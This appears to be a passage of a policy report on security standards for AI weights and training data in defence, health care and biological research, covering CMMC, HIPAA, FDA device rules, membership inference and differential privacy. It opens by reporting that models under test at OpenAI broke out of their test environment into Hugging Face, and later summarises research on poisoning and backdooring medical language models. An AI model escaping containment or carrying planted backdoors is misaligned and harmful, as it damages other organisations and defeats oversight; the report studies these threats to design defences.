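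This gap already matters. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and a scale based on staff and budget has no obvious place for such an attacker. The models started inside OpenAI's own test environment, much as an insider starts with a login. No outsider had to hire them, and copies of a model cost little to start. A standard could address this by treating every running copy as an untrusted user, with its own narrow permissions and no contact with other copies unless the task requires it.

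The incident is also a matter for standards because the victim was another company. Hugging Face could neither influence nor check how well OpenAI isolated its tests. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack. As long as each developer decides privately how much containment is enough, other organisations bear part of the risk if it decides wrongly.

An outsider could easily test some containment requirements. A standard could forbid live internet access during training and testing, and set a maximum time for halting a job. An assessor could then place a harmless program in the environment and see whether it can reach the internet, or give an unannounced order to halt and time the response. The time matters because, by the earlier arithmetic, a connection of 10 gigabits per second would carry 15% of the example model's weights in two minutes. The assessor would also need to establish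 how long staff take to notice a problem and order a halt, and whether halting a model also stops a transfer it has already begun.

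## What would a standard for military and intelligence work require?

RAND bases its security levels on the attacker, while the US Defense Department sets stricter rules for networks, buildings and staff the more harm disclosure of the information could do. Officials wrote most of these rules with documents in mind, so anyone who trains a military model has to work out how the rules apply to it.

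### Where the data puts the model

The least sensitive protected material is federal contract information, meaning unpublished information that a company receives or produces under a government contract. Controlled unclassified information, such as drawings of an aircraft part, is more sensitive. The Department of War defines it as information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to protect.

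A contractor that keeps controlled unclassified information on its own computers has to follow NIST SP 800-171. The US Department of Defense enforces Revision 2, which has 110 requirements, although NIST published a third revision in 2024. The requirements cover matters such as who may log in, what the system records, and how staff handle disks and visitors. A training cluster that holds such information has to meet them just as an office network does. But NIST chose the requirements to protect confidentiality, so a contractor could meet all 110 and still train a model on data that an employee had tampered with, such as aerial photographs in which tanks had been relabelled as lorries.

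When the department itself uses a commercial cloud, it assigns the service an Impact Level. The current levels are 2, 4, 5 and 6, and they build on FedRAMP, the federal approval scheme for cloud services. At Level 5, the provider must keep federal government work physically separate from other customers' work. This removes much of the danger of sharing accelerators, though two agencies may still share one.

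A contractor doing classified work needs a clearance, as does each person with access, and a government office has to authorise the system before anyone puts classified information on it. Intelligence from sensitive sources also has to stay in a specially built and accredited room.

| Training data | Main rules | Where the model could train and run |
|---|---|---|
| Federal contract information | 15 basic requirements | The contractor's business network |
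| Controlled unclassified information held by a contractor | SP 800-171 | A protected company network or an approved cloud |
| The same information in the department's cloud | Impact Level 4, or 5 if more sensitive | A government section of a commercial cloud |
| Secret | Impact Level 6 in the cloud; rules for classified systems elsewhere | A network cut off from the internet, with cleared staff |
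| Top Secret and sensitive intelligence | Intelligence agencies' own rules | An isolated network inside an accredited room |

National security systems are a legal category that includes all classified systems and some unclassified ones, such as those that are part of a weapon. Officials keep separate ratings for the confidentiality, integrity and availability of these systems, whereas NIST's approach for civilian systems uses the highest of the three as a single overall rating. Separate ratings suit machine learning better. For example, a model that predicts engine faults in a warship could get strong protection against tampering without equally strong protection against disclosure.

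### Do weights inherit the classification of their training data?

The rules above determine where the data may go, but the classification of the finished weights is less clear. Suppose the contractor fine-tunes its vehicle-recognition model on 40,000 Secret satellite images. The government does not appear to have published a general rule on whether the new weights are Secret too.

The argument that weights trained on classified images are themselves classified rests on derivative classification. Under the 2009 executive order on classified information, anyone who restates classified information or generates it in a new form must carry over the source's marking. Weights are arguably a new form of the images, since an attacker may be able to extract fragments of the images from them. The model's abilities could also reveal classified information. If it recognises a vehicle that has never appeared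 in public, anyone who tests it learns that the United States has pictures of that vehicle.

A product based on a secret report is not automatically secret, however. An official can write an unclassified summary by leaving the secrets out, and most of what a vehicle detector learns is about edges, shapes and textures. By this reasoning, weights could be unclassified if they reveal nothing secret, but that is hard to prove without a dependable test for memorised data.

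The cautious default is to give the weights the highest marking of any data used to train them. Staff must then count, store and destroy every checkpoint as a classified object, and engineers on an unclassified network cannot use improvements the model gained on a Secret one.

A model may even need more protection than any of the data it was trained on. The same order lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal a secret that no single item does. For example, a model trained on thousands of unclassified maintenance logs might reveal how much of an air fleet is fit to fly.

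Developers can avoid much of the problem by not training on secrets. They copy a finished model onto the classified network, freeze its weights and supply secret documents with each request. The prompts, answers and logs are then classified, but the weights contain nothing from them. The copy normally has to stay on that network, while the developer keeps the original outside. Section 6603 of the 2026 defence policy law calls for standards for testing publicly available models hosted in classified environments, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity*.

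If a model must be trained on secrets, engineers can keep what it learns in an adapter, a small file of extra weights used with the original ones. Then only the adapter needs the higher marking. A standard could require a named official to decide the status of the weights before training begins, with the highest marking as the default.

### What Congress ordered

The National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, the annual U.S. defence policy law enacted on 18 December 2025, has two main sections on the security of military AI. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) concerns the Department of Defense's own systems and the models it uses in national defence. It gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to develop and implement a department-wide policy for them. The policy must cover their whole life cycle, set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring, and include staff training.

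Section 1512 names seven threats that the policy must address:

- malicious code hidden in a saved model file
- tampering with a model
- leaks of data
- prompts that hijack a model
- copying a model by querying it
- jailbreaks, which get around a model's safety limits
- attacks through suppliers

The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) covers any organisation that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI for the Department of Defense under a contract or other agreement. The protected technology is any AI system the department acquires, along with its source code, weights, training data, development methods and the software used to evaluate its trustworthiness. If the department buys access to a general-purpose model, the rules could extend to weights that millions of ordinary customers also use. A contractor that uses AI only for its own bookkeeping appears to fall outside the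 section.

The Secretary has to write a security framework for this technology that covers theft, accidental exposure, tampering, counterfeit parts and poisoned data, along with continuous monitoring and incident reports. Congress asked for both physical security and cybersecurity, but the list of required topics has no entry on buildings, locks or visitors. The entry on staff refers to insider threats in the department's own workforce, but the people best placed to copy a contractor's weights usually work for the contractor. The list is not exhaustive, so the drafters can and should add physical security and insider threats among contractors' staff.

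Protection has to be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering could do to national security or foreign policy. The most capable systems take priority. For the strictest tier, Congress wants protection similar to that of national security systems. This requirement is imprecise because such systems range from unclassified weapon components to Top Secret networks. The department could be more precise by assigning one of RAND's levels to each tier.

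Congress also told the department to tailor its contract requirements narrowly to the technology and the task. For example, a cloud operator that only stores encrypted weights might have to prove that its staff cannot obtain the keys, while the company that trained the model would have to account for its training data.

The Secretary's most contested duty is probably to "weigh the costs of slowing the development and deployment" of AI against the security benefits of each new requirement. Congress gave no formula for weighing them. A two-day check of a new dataset might be acceptable for a model that recognises submarines, but not for one that has to learn a new type of enemy drone by the next day. The law calls for the trade-offs to be transparent within the department, which could at least stop a programme manager from dropping a safeguard without recording why.

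Another part of the Act, Section 6601, could help defend against the strongest attackers. It directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states. According to WilmerHale, the agency is to share unclassified and classified versions with private companies. The classified version may be more useful, because a contractor cannot easily learn on its own how a foreign intelligence service operates.

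Crowell & Moring point out in *CMMC for AI?* (2026) that section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. It required only a status update to Congress by 16 June 2026, the day the section 1512 policy was also due. A report on the department's existing AI security practices, their gaps and the risks of foreign models was due on 31 August. In early August, a Washington Examiner opinion article, *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, described that report as still to come. The department does not appear to have published the policy, the update or the report. The law requires it to send the update and the report to congressional committees but not to publish them, so it may have met those deadlines.

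### How CMMC works, and why the Pentagon suspended most of it

Congress wants the department to build the AI framework, as far as feasible, as an extension of its existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). CMMC mainly checks whether contractors meet requirements that other documents already impose. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to officially implement CMMC requirements in contracts by Nov. 10* reports that the Pentagon cut CMMC from five levels to three after companies complained about complexity.

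| Level | What the contractor handles | Requirements | Check in the original plan | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 basic requirements | Yearly self-assessment | In force |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | The 110 in SP 800-171 Revision 2 | Outside assessment for many contractors, self-assessment for others | Self-assessment every three years, confirmed yearly |
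| 3 | Information for high-priority programmes that face sophisticated attackers | Level 2 plus controls from SP 800-172, a stricter NIST catalogue | Government assessment | Suspended |

At Level 2, but not Level 1, a contractor may pass conditionally with some requirements unmet, as long as it fixes them within 180 days.

The first phase began on 10 November 2025, when the department started requiring self-assessments in contracts. The second, due a year later, would have required many Level 2 contractors to get a certificate from an outside assessor before they could win work. According to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, those assessors would have read policies and technical records, interviewed staff and tested selected safeguards. Level 3 assessments were to follow in November 2027, and CMMC was to reach all covered contracts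 a year after that.

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second and later phases of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) attributes the decision to "prohibitive compliance costs and bureaucratic burdens" and cites Small Business Administration reports that the scheme was driving innovative firms out of defence work. Officials also wanted faster purchasing. In Lopez's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026), Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, gave the further reason that there were too few assessors to examine everyone by November. CSIS counted 92 approved assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors in late 2025.

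Published cost figures cover different things. The Pentagon had estimated that a small company would spend about $102,000 on its first outside Level 2 assessment, with about $31,000 going to the assessor and most of the rest to preparation, documents and staff time. The estimate excluded the cost of meeting the 110 requirements, because contractors with controlled unclassified information have had to meet them since 2017. The Small Business Administration's figure of up to $594,000 is for total costs, according to CSIS. Washington Technology's *CMMC suspension caught industry off guard, but the reasons did not* (2026) gives almost the same number, $600,000, as the possible price of an assessment alone.

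If CSIS's reading is right, the outside assessment makes up roughly a sixth of the larger figure. A firm with poor security would have to spend most of that money even after the suspension, because its contracts still require it to protect the information. The department still enforces SP 800-171 through self-assessments and some government inspections, and a contractor that lies about its compliance risks a lawsuit under the False Claims Act.

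The Pentagon gave a task force 60 days, until mid-September, to review the scheme. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reported that on 9 September Davies's staff were still reading more than 1,100 responses from industry, over half of which supported the pause and some kind of reform. Companies also complained that they couldn't tell which systems needed protection because officials marked controlled information inconsistently.

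By late October the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026). In *CMMC Pause*, Hive Systems, a company that sells compliance services, lists clearer marking, more consistent guidance for assessors, credit for work done under other security schemes and a move to Revision 3 of SP 800-171. The task force also discussed restarting the second phase in a narrower form. The department had approved none of these options. In December a Florida assessment firm sued the Pentagon, accusing it of bypassing public rulemaking when it suspended the checks (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements*, 2026).

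### Should AI security ride on CMMC?

The case for using CMMC is partly practical. Contractors have spent years preparing for it, contracting officers know how to write it into a tender, and a company that already protects its office network would not need a second set of passwords, logs and training courses for its AI cluster. A separate scheme would duplicate much of this and might take as long to set up as CMMC did.

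Supporters also have evidence that somebody needs to check contractors' compliance. In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general examined ten research contractors and, according to CSIS, found all ten in violation of NIST's requirements. The sample is small, but research contractors are the kind of organisation likely to train military models. Jacob Horne of Summit 7, which sells contractors help with CMMC and so gains from strict checks, calls letting contractors "grade their own homework" a failure (Breaking Defense, 2026). Katie Arrington, who oversaw the scheme's entry into contracts as acting chief information officer, argues in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (Arrington, 2026) that this is the wrong time to loosen the standard.

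Opponents can point to CMMC's slow rollout. The Pentagon announced the program in 2019 and first put it into contracts in November 2025. HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review* reports that implementation was largely on hold through 2022, 2023 and much of 2024 while officials finished the regulations. If AI rules took as long, developers would release several generations of models before the rules applied. CMMC certificates would generally have lasted three years, during which a developer might replace its base model, its accelerators and most of its training data. Harper reports that Davies herself said at the Billington CyberSecurity Summit in September that compliance is a check at one moment and "doesn't equal security". She wants continuous checks instead.

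Shortages of assessors could make the delay worse. George Mason University's *CMMC Phase 2 Delay* (2026) warns that a company may be ready for assessment but lose time because no assessor is available. Few existing assessors are likely to know how to inspect an accelerator network or a checkpoint store. *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026) reports that universities, which do much early defence research, have also asked for more flexible requirements.

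Another problem is that CMMC applies to contractors because they hold government information, while section 1513 applies because they supply AI. If a developer trains a model on public data and sells it to the department, the model's weights may contain no controlled information. A Level 2 assessor could then check the sales team's file server but leave out the training cluster, which is the system a spy would attack. Extending CMMC to AI would therefore take a new rule that requires protection for weights, checkpoints and training data even when they are not marked as controlled information.

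The standard would also need to cover more than SP 800-171 and CMMC do. SP 800-171 protects secrecy, but a commander also needs to know that nobody has altered the model. Davies complained that CMMC contains nothing on the operational technology of a factory. That omission would also matter in a data centre, which cannot run without the power and cooling that such technology controls.

The objections about speed are convincing, but they apply more to the certificate than to enforcing security through contracts. A sensible compromise would leave ordinary network security to SP 800-171 and CMMC, and put the AI requirements in a separate technical annex that the department could update without rewriting the whole regulation. Contractors would need a new check after a specified change, such as a different base model, a new source of training data or a move to another cluster. A start-up whose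 model predicts when lorries need repair could assess itself, while government teams would examine the most capable or dangerous systems. Only a few companies build such systems, so the shortage of private assessors would matter much less.

If the court hearing the lawsuit decides that the department cannot pause CMMC without formal rulemaking, the department may also be unable to make other changes to the scheme quickly. That would be another reason to keep fast-changing technical details out of the regulation.

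The department also has to avoid duplicating requirements. Section 1533 of the same Act creates a team to assess AI models, and WilmerHale gives June 2027 as the deadline for the team's framework, which must include security requirements. A supplier could end up proving the same safeguard to that team and to a CMMC assessor. The department's cyber assessment and red teams, which already attack its systems to find weaknesses, could do the testing if they were trained in machine learning. They could try to steal a checkpoint or alter a dataset, and the department would learn more from that than from a contractor's written assurance. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) notes that section 1507 stops the Secretary from abolishing certain of these teams without a certification to Congress.

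## What would a standard for patient data and medical devices require?

The Pentagon's rules depend mostly on how secret the information is, while American health privacy rules depend more on who holds it. The privacy rules cover a hospital's copy of an X-ray but usually not a copy the patient uploads to a wellness app. Machine learning in health care falls under two sets of rules, one for the patient records a model learns from and one for the devices a model runs in. A model's weights are learned from the records and then used in the device, and neither set of rules fully addresses them.

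### What HIPAA asks of a hospital that trains a model

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) and can fine organisations that break it. According to HHS, the rule covers health plans, most health care providers, the clearing houses that process their data, and "business associates", which are companies that handle records on behalf of the others. A cloud company that rents accelerators to a hospital for training a model on identifiable records would normally be a business associate, and so would a developer that trains the model for the hospital.

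The rule calls for administrative, physical and technical safeguards. A hospital must analyse the risks to its electronic patient information, control who can see it, log access, train staff and plan for emergencies. Some specifications are "required" and others "addressable". A hospital may skip an addressable one that it considers unreasonable for its circumstances, as long as it records why and uses an equivalent safeguard where that is reasonable. Encryption is addressable, so a clinic could lawfully store unencrypted checkpoints if its written reasons were good enough.

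The proposed revision, HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), would remove most of this discretion. It would require encryption and multi-factor login, with limited exceptions. Hospitals would have to segment their networks, scan for weaknesses every six months, and run a penetration test and a compliance audit every year. They would also need written procedures for restoring important systems within 72 hours. Business associates would have to certify each year, based on an expert's written analysis, that their technical safeguards were in place.

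The most useful addition for a training environment is probably an inventory of equipment with a map of how patient information moves through it. Whoever draws the map would have to look for copies of that information that accumulate in data-cleaning folders and checkpoint stores.

Two gaps would remain even if HHS adopted the whole proposal. In its preamble, the department wrote that HIPAA protects patient information in AI training data and prediction models that a covered organisation holds, but the proposal gives a hospital no way to tell whether a particular set of weights contains patient information. The rule also doesn't apply to properly de-identified records, so a developer that buys such records and trains on them elsewhere has no duties under the Security Rule, however much the model memorises.

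The revision isn't close to taking effect. HHS moved the projected date for the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and changed the rule's status from "final rule stage" to "long term actions". Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) cautions that such dates are only projections. The existing rule applies in the meantime. On 19 November 2026, HHS finalized changes to the separate Privacy Rule, which do not alter the security requirements. *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes* (Hellman, 2026) describes these changes as strengthening patients' access to their records and making it easier to share records for coordinated care.

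Makers of health record software have a narrower complaint. The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) objects that the proposed rule would require encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. The omission keeps the rule from going out of date, but one assessor could pass a hospital that another fails. HHS could avoid both problems by publishing a list of accepted standards and updating it separately from the rule.

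### Research on records that stay where they are

HIPAA mainly covers how an organisation guards its own records, but medical researchers often need records held by other organisations. Many now work in a secure research environment, a computing service where they can analyse records but not download them. They log in to a remote desktop with no open internet connection, work on data without names or addresses, and ask staff to check anything they want to take out.

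Many of these services organise their rules around the "Five Safes", a framework that grew out of work at the UK's Office for National Statistics. Each "safe" is a question about a proposed use of data, and training a model makes most of these questions harder to answer.

| Safe | Question | What changes when the researcher trains a model |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Is this an appropriate use of the data? | The model may have other uses after the project ends |
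| People | Can the researchers be trusted to follow the rules? | They also need to know how models leak |
| Settings | Does the environment prevent unauthorised access and copying? | Researchers want to bring in accelerators, software packages and ready-made models |
| Data | Has someone reduced the risk of identifying patients? | Clinical notes and scans are harder to strip of identifying details than tables |
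| Outputs | Could the results identify anyone? | Nobody can read a file of weights |

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, will make such environments compulsory for much of the health research in Europe. Most of its rules on research use apply from March 2029. The permitted purposes include training algorithms. Researchers will work in "secure processing environments" that admit only people named in a permit and log what they do. They may download only non-personal data. The European Commission has until March 2027 to set the detailed security requirements.

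Whether a model can leave will therefore depend on whether its weights count as non-personal. The European Data Protection Board (2024), in its *Opinion 28/2024* on AI models, held that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A developer has to show that the chance of extracting personal data, from the weights or by querying the model, is insignificant. The board left the choice of test to developers and regulators.

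### How a finished model gives patients away

Checking a table of averages is fairly simple. If a table gives the mean blood pressure of 1,000 patients, no single patient has much effect on it, and staff can apply rules of thumb such as withholding any figure that describes fewer than ten people. A model is harder to check because it may have millions of weights, and some of them may depend heavily on one unusual patient.

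Membership inference exploits models' tendency to be more confident about records they trained on. An attacker can submit a person's details and check how confident the model's answer is. In a hypothetical example, a cancer clinic trains a model on 1,000 patients and puts it online. An attacker has medical details for 10,000 local people, including all 1,000 patients, and wants to identify the patients. A person picked at random from the 10,000 would be a patient 10% of the time.

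| The attacker flags anyone for whom confidence exceeds | Patients flagged, of 1,000 | Others flagged, of 9,000 | Share of flagged people who are patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 900 | 40% |
| 99.9% | 50 | 9 | 85% |

The second attack finds far fewer patients but is much worse for them, because the attacker can be fairly sure that they have cancer. An assessor who looked only at average success might miss it. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2022) therefore argue that testers should count how many members of the training data an attack identifies while wrongly flagging very few non-members.

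A dishonest researcher could also use the weights to smuggle data out. In *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017) wrote training code that hid training examples in a model's weights with little effect on its accuracy. Staff who saw only the weights and test scores would have no reason to suspect this.

### Differential privacy and its price

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the result. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one patient's records. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

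P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The smaller ε is, the less the result can depend on that patient. δ allows for a tiny chance that the limit fails. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, an attack that wrongly flags 0.1% of outsiders can correctly flag at most about 0.27% of patients, because e^ε is then about 2.7. In the example above, the stricter attack could find at most about three patients instead of 50, alongside the same nine outsiders. If ε is 8, e^ε is almost 3,000 and the formula sets no limit in this example, although real attacks usually do worse than the formula allows.

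In the usual method, the training software calculates separately how each example would change the weights. It shrinks any change above a set size, adds random noise to the total, and tracks ε. The noise makes the model less accurate. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, Chu and colleagues, 2016) tested the method on handwritten digits. A model trained without it was right 98.3% of the time, compared with 97% for one trained with it at an ε of 8, 95% at 2 and 90% at 0.5.

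The loss can be tolerable in medicine if the dataset is large. *Preserving Fairness and Diagnostic Accuracy in Private Large-Scale AI Models for Medical Imaging* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues, 2024) reports on models trained on more than 190,000 chest X-rays. On a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect diagnosis scores 100, privacy at an ε of about 8 reduced the score from about 90 to 87. The loss is likely to be larger for hospitals with only a few thousand scans and for patients with rare diseases, because the method limits what a model can learn from any one case.

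Differential privacy weakens language models more. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with an ε of at most 2. Google said its abilities were similar to those of models trained without differential privacy about five years earlier. The guarantee covers only a single passage of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), but the notes of a patient with a long illness may fill 50 such passages. A health standard should therefore require developers to calculate and state ε per patient.

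### Checking a model before it leaves

Because few medical models use differential privacy, the staff of secure environments need another way to judge models that researchers want to take out. In 2022 GRAIMATTER, a UK project led from the University of Dundee, compared the risk of disclosure across kinds of model and settings, and tested tools for measuring it. It found some models unsuitable for release in their ordinary form. For example, a nearest-neighbour model classifies a new patient by finding similar old ones, so its file contains the old patients' records. Many support vector machines, another common type of model, also store some patient records.

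SACRO, a follow-up project led from the University of the West of England, built software for checking outputs. One tool examines tables and regression results as researchers produce them and passes doubtful ones to a person. *Safe Machine Learning Model Release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes a package for checking models. Before training, it warns researchers who choose risky settings. After training, it lets staff attack the model with membership inference and similar methods, and gives them a report.

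These attacks can take a lot of computing, since some involve training many imitation models for comparison. In *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-based Classification Models to Membership Inference Attack*, Preen and Smith (2025) later looked for warning signs that take less computing to find in models built from branching yes-or-no questions. The riskiest combinations of settings were similar across datasets, so staff can rule them out before training. More accurate models were not noticeably more vulnerable, which suggests that researchers can often choose safer settings without losing accuracy.

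Preen and Smith's method reduces the number of models that need a full attack, but they are clear that it cannot certify a model as safe. Passing the full attack doesn't prove a model safe either, because someone may devise a better attack after the model has left the secure environment. The UK tools were also developed around models that classify rows in a table, and they offer much less help with a language model fine-tuned on clinical notes. For such language models, it is usually safer to keep the weights inside the secure environment and let approved outsiders send a limited number of queries.

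### Security rules for a model inside a device

Once a model becomes part of a scanner or a heart monitor, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the product. Section 524B of the federal law on food, drugs and devices applies to any "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. The FDA interprets this broadly, counting even a USB port used only for servicing as an ability to connect.

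The law is binding, and a manufacturer that applies to sell a cyber device has to supply three things:

- a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses after sale, including how it will disclose them
- processes that give reasonable assurance of the security of the device and related systems
- a software bill of materials, which lists the software components, including commercial and open-source ones

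FDA's current guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), explains what the agency recommends. It isn't binding, and manufacturers may satisfy the law in other ways.

The FDA recommends that manufacturers start with a threat model, which describes who could attack the device, how, and what would stop them. Manufacturers should assume that the hospital's network is hostile and that an intruder can change, block or replay messages. The threat model should also cover suppliers, the factory, maintenance and disposal. The agency considers it impossible to estimate the probability of an attack from past incidents, so it asks how easily someone could exploit each weakness. This makes sense for backdoors, because attackers trigger them deliberately.

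For each item on the component list, the manufacturer should state whether anyone still maintains it and when support will end. A hospital can use the list to quickly identify which of its machines contain a newly discovered flaw. But because the list covers only software, it can show that a device uses a particular version of PyTorch without giving any information about the images the model learned from.

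Section 524B requires manufacturers to release routine patches on a regular cycle they can justify, and to patch critical weaknesses as soon as possible. The FDA also asks how long a manufacturer takes to fix a weakness and how long the fix takes to reach devices in use.

In January 2025, FDA staff published a separate draft that contains the agency's advice on attacks against AI. The draft lists seven risks: data poisoning, copying a model or inferring details from it, inputs designed to deceive it, data leaks, overfitting (learning the training examples too closely), bias, and a gradual decline in performance. Under the draft, manufacturers should explain how their tests address these risks. The tests should at least include feeding the device malformed inputs and having specialists try to break in.

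Both tests are good at finding ordinary software flaws, but they are unlikely to find a backdoor, which responds to a well-formed image, or to show that a model has memorised patient data. The draft's other suggestions against poisoning are more relevant. They include checking where data came from, searching for anomalies and comparing cryptographic hashes.

Some of the controls the FDA suggests against forged training data don't match the threat. One is hidden watermarks that prove who owns a model, which would do nothing about the forgery. Another is a cryptographic technique that lets several hospitals train a model together without showing one another their records. This protects privacy but could make forged records harder to find, because no hospital can inspect the others' data. Differential privacy, which the FDA also suggests, fits better because it limits how much a single false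 record can change the model.

The draft is almost two years old and still refers to the FDA's 2023 cybersecurity guidance, which the agency has since replaced. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing the draft is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October.

Rules for devices built on generative models are less developed. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for public comment on how to regulate these devices. According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), the FDA's paper contains 26 questions and isn't even draft guidance. One topic is "device master files" for foundation models. Suppliers already use such files to give the FDA confidential details that they don't want to share with the device manufacturer, so a foundation model developer could perhaps use one to document its training data.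 MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

### Poisoning a medical language model

Published experiments suggest that the future guidance will have to deal with data poisoning, the planting of false material in training data. *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025) searched The Pile, a public collection of training text, for medical terms. It found more than a quarter of them in parts, such as copied web pages, where an outsider could plant such material.

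The team then had a commercial chatbot write articles containing medical falsehoods, and trained language models of 1.3 billion and 4 billion parameters on text that included them. Clinicians judged the models' answers without knowing which models had been trained on the falsehoods. In one test, replacing 0.001% of the larger model's training text (one million of 100 billion tokens) with vaccine misinformation increased harmful output by 4.8%. The attack took 2,000 short articles, which cost about $5 to generate.

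The increase is modest, but the poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard tests of medical and general ability. A hospital that chose a model by its test scores would have no warning that it was poisoned. The team had more success with a filter that compared medical statements in the models' answers with a database of established relationships between diseases, drugs and treatments. The filter caught about 92% of harmful passages, though by the published accuracy figures, roughly a fifth of the passages it flagged were harmless.

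Alber and colleagues estimated that altering the same share of a 70-billion-parameter model's training text would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. Souly and colleagues later found that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every model size they tested, but medical misinformation may require more. Their backdoors depended on a rare trigger phrase that hardly appears in clean text, whereas a false claim about vaccines is counteracted by a great many true statements. The number of poisoned documents needed may well grow with the dataset.

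An attacker can also alter a finished model. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* notes that clinical researchers often reuse pre-trained models shared by others. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers inserted incorrect biomedical facts into a model by changing 1.1% of its weights. They confirmed the effect on 1,025 of these facts, and the model's performance on other biomedical tasks was maintained. A signed hash would catch such a change only if the change was made after the developer signed the file.

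*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* examined malicious prompts and also fine-tuning, another route of attack. Mixing false examples into the fine-tuning data again barely changed scores on medical tests. It did shift the model's weights noticeably, which could one day help assessors detect tampering if they have a clean copy for comparison.

### Controls for a health overlay

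A health overlay could take encryption, access limits and logging from SP 800-53, as the hospital group did for its checkpoints. The controls below would have to be new, because the binding rules for patient records and devices don't specify them.

| Control | What an assessor would check | Why the nearest rule falls short |
|---|---|---|
| A named official decides before training whether the weights count as patient information; the default is yes | The dated decision, and whether staff handle checkpoints accordingly | HIPAA has no test for weights |
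| Staff attack each model before its weights leave, against a pass mark set in advance | Results on patients held back from training, with separate figures for rare diseases | The European Health Data Space bars personal data from leaving, but its text sets no test for models |
| Staff of the secure environment, rather than the researcher, produce the released copy by running code they have reviewed | The review record and the hash of the released file | Ordinary output checks suit tables |
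| The component list includes the base model, datasets and sources of labels | Whether staff can trace a randomly chosen training image to the clinic that supplied it | Section 524B's list covers software |
| Clinicians test for planted falsehoods with questions that the developer has never seen | The questions, the ratings, and a repeat after every change of model | The FDA's draft isn't binding, and the two tests it recommends as a minimum mainly find software flaws |
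| The manufacturer can withdraw bad data as well as bad code | A rehearsal in which someone declares one data source poisoned | Section 524B requires patches but gives no procedure for retraining |

The pass mark will cause the most argument. A standard could allow an attack to identify no more than 0.3% of patients in the training data while wrongly flagging 0.1% of people outside it, which is close to the limit guaranteed by differential privacy with ε = 1. In a test with 1,000 patients, 0.3% is only three people, so chance alone could decide whether the model passes. Small hospitals would need to pool their tests or keep their model weights in-house.

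The component list has to stay with the weights when a hospital passes them to a manufacturer. Otherwise, a hospital that discovers a poisoned batch of scans might be unable to tell which devices use models trained on it. The manufacturer of an affected device would need a fallback while it retrains the model, because retraining can change the model's answers about every patient and requires new clinical tests. It could return to an earlier version or have radiologists read scans without the model. The FDA already lets manufacturers seek advance approval for specified changes to an AI model, and these could sensibly include retraining without a withdrawn source.

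## What would a standard for biological research data require?

A hospital that trains a model on patient records worries that the model will reveal information about a patient. A virus laboratory may hold no personal data and still have good reason to keep its measurements out of training data, because a model could learn from them how to make a pathogen more dangerous. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University says that society protects individual patients well but has weaker safeguards for risks where "basically the globe is your patient".

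The tools for protecting patients help little with pathogen data. Differential privacy masks single records but still lets a model learn patterns that run through thousands of them, and the dangerous information lies in those patterns. Staff who check a model for traces of identifiable people would find none. A standard for pathogen data therefore has to first specify which data may be used for training. The main US security rule for research genomes doesn't address this because it covers human data.

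### The NIH rule for human genomes

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of US medical research, keeps people's genetic data in repositories that researchers must apply to use. Since 25 January 2025, approved users have had to attest that their institution meets SP 800-171, the catalogue of security requirements that defence contractors follow. The rule also covers rented cloud systems (NIH, 2024). Researchers outside the United States who can't meet SP 800-171 may use ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002 instead.

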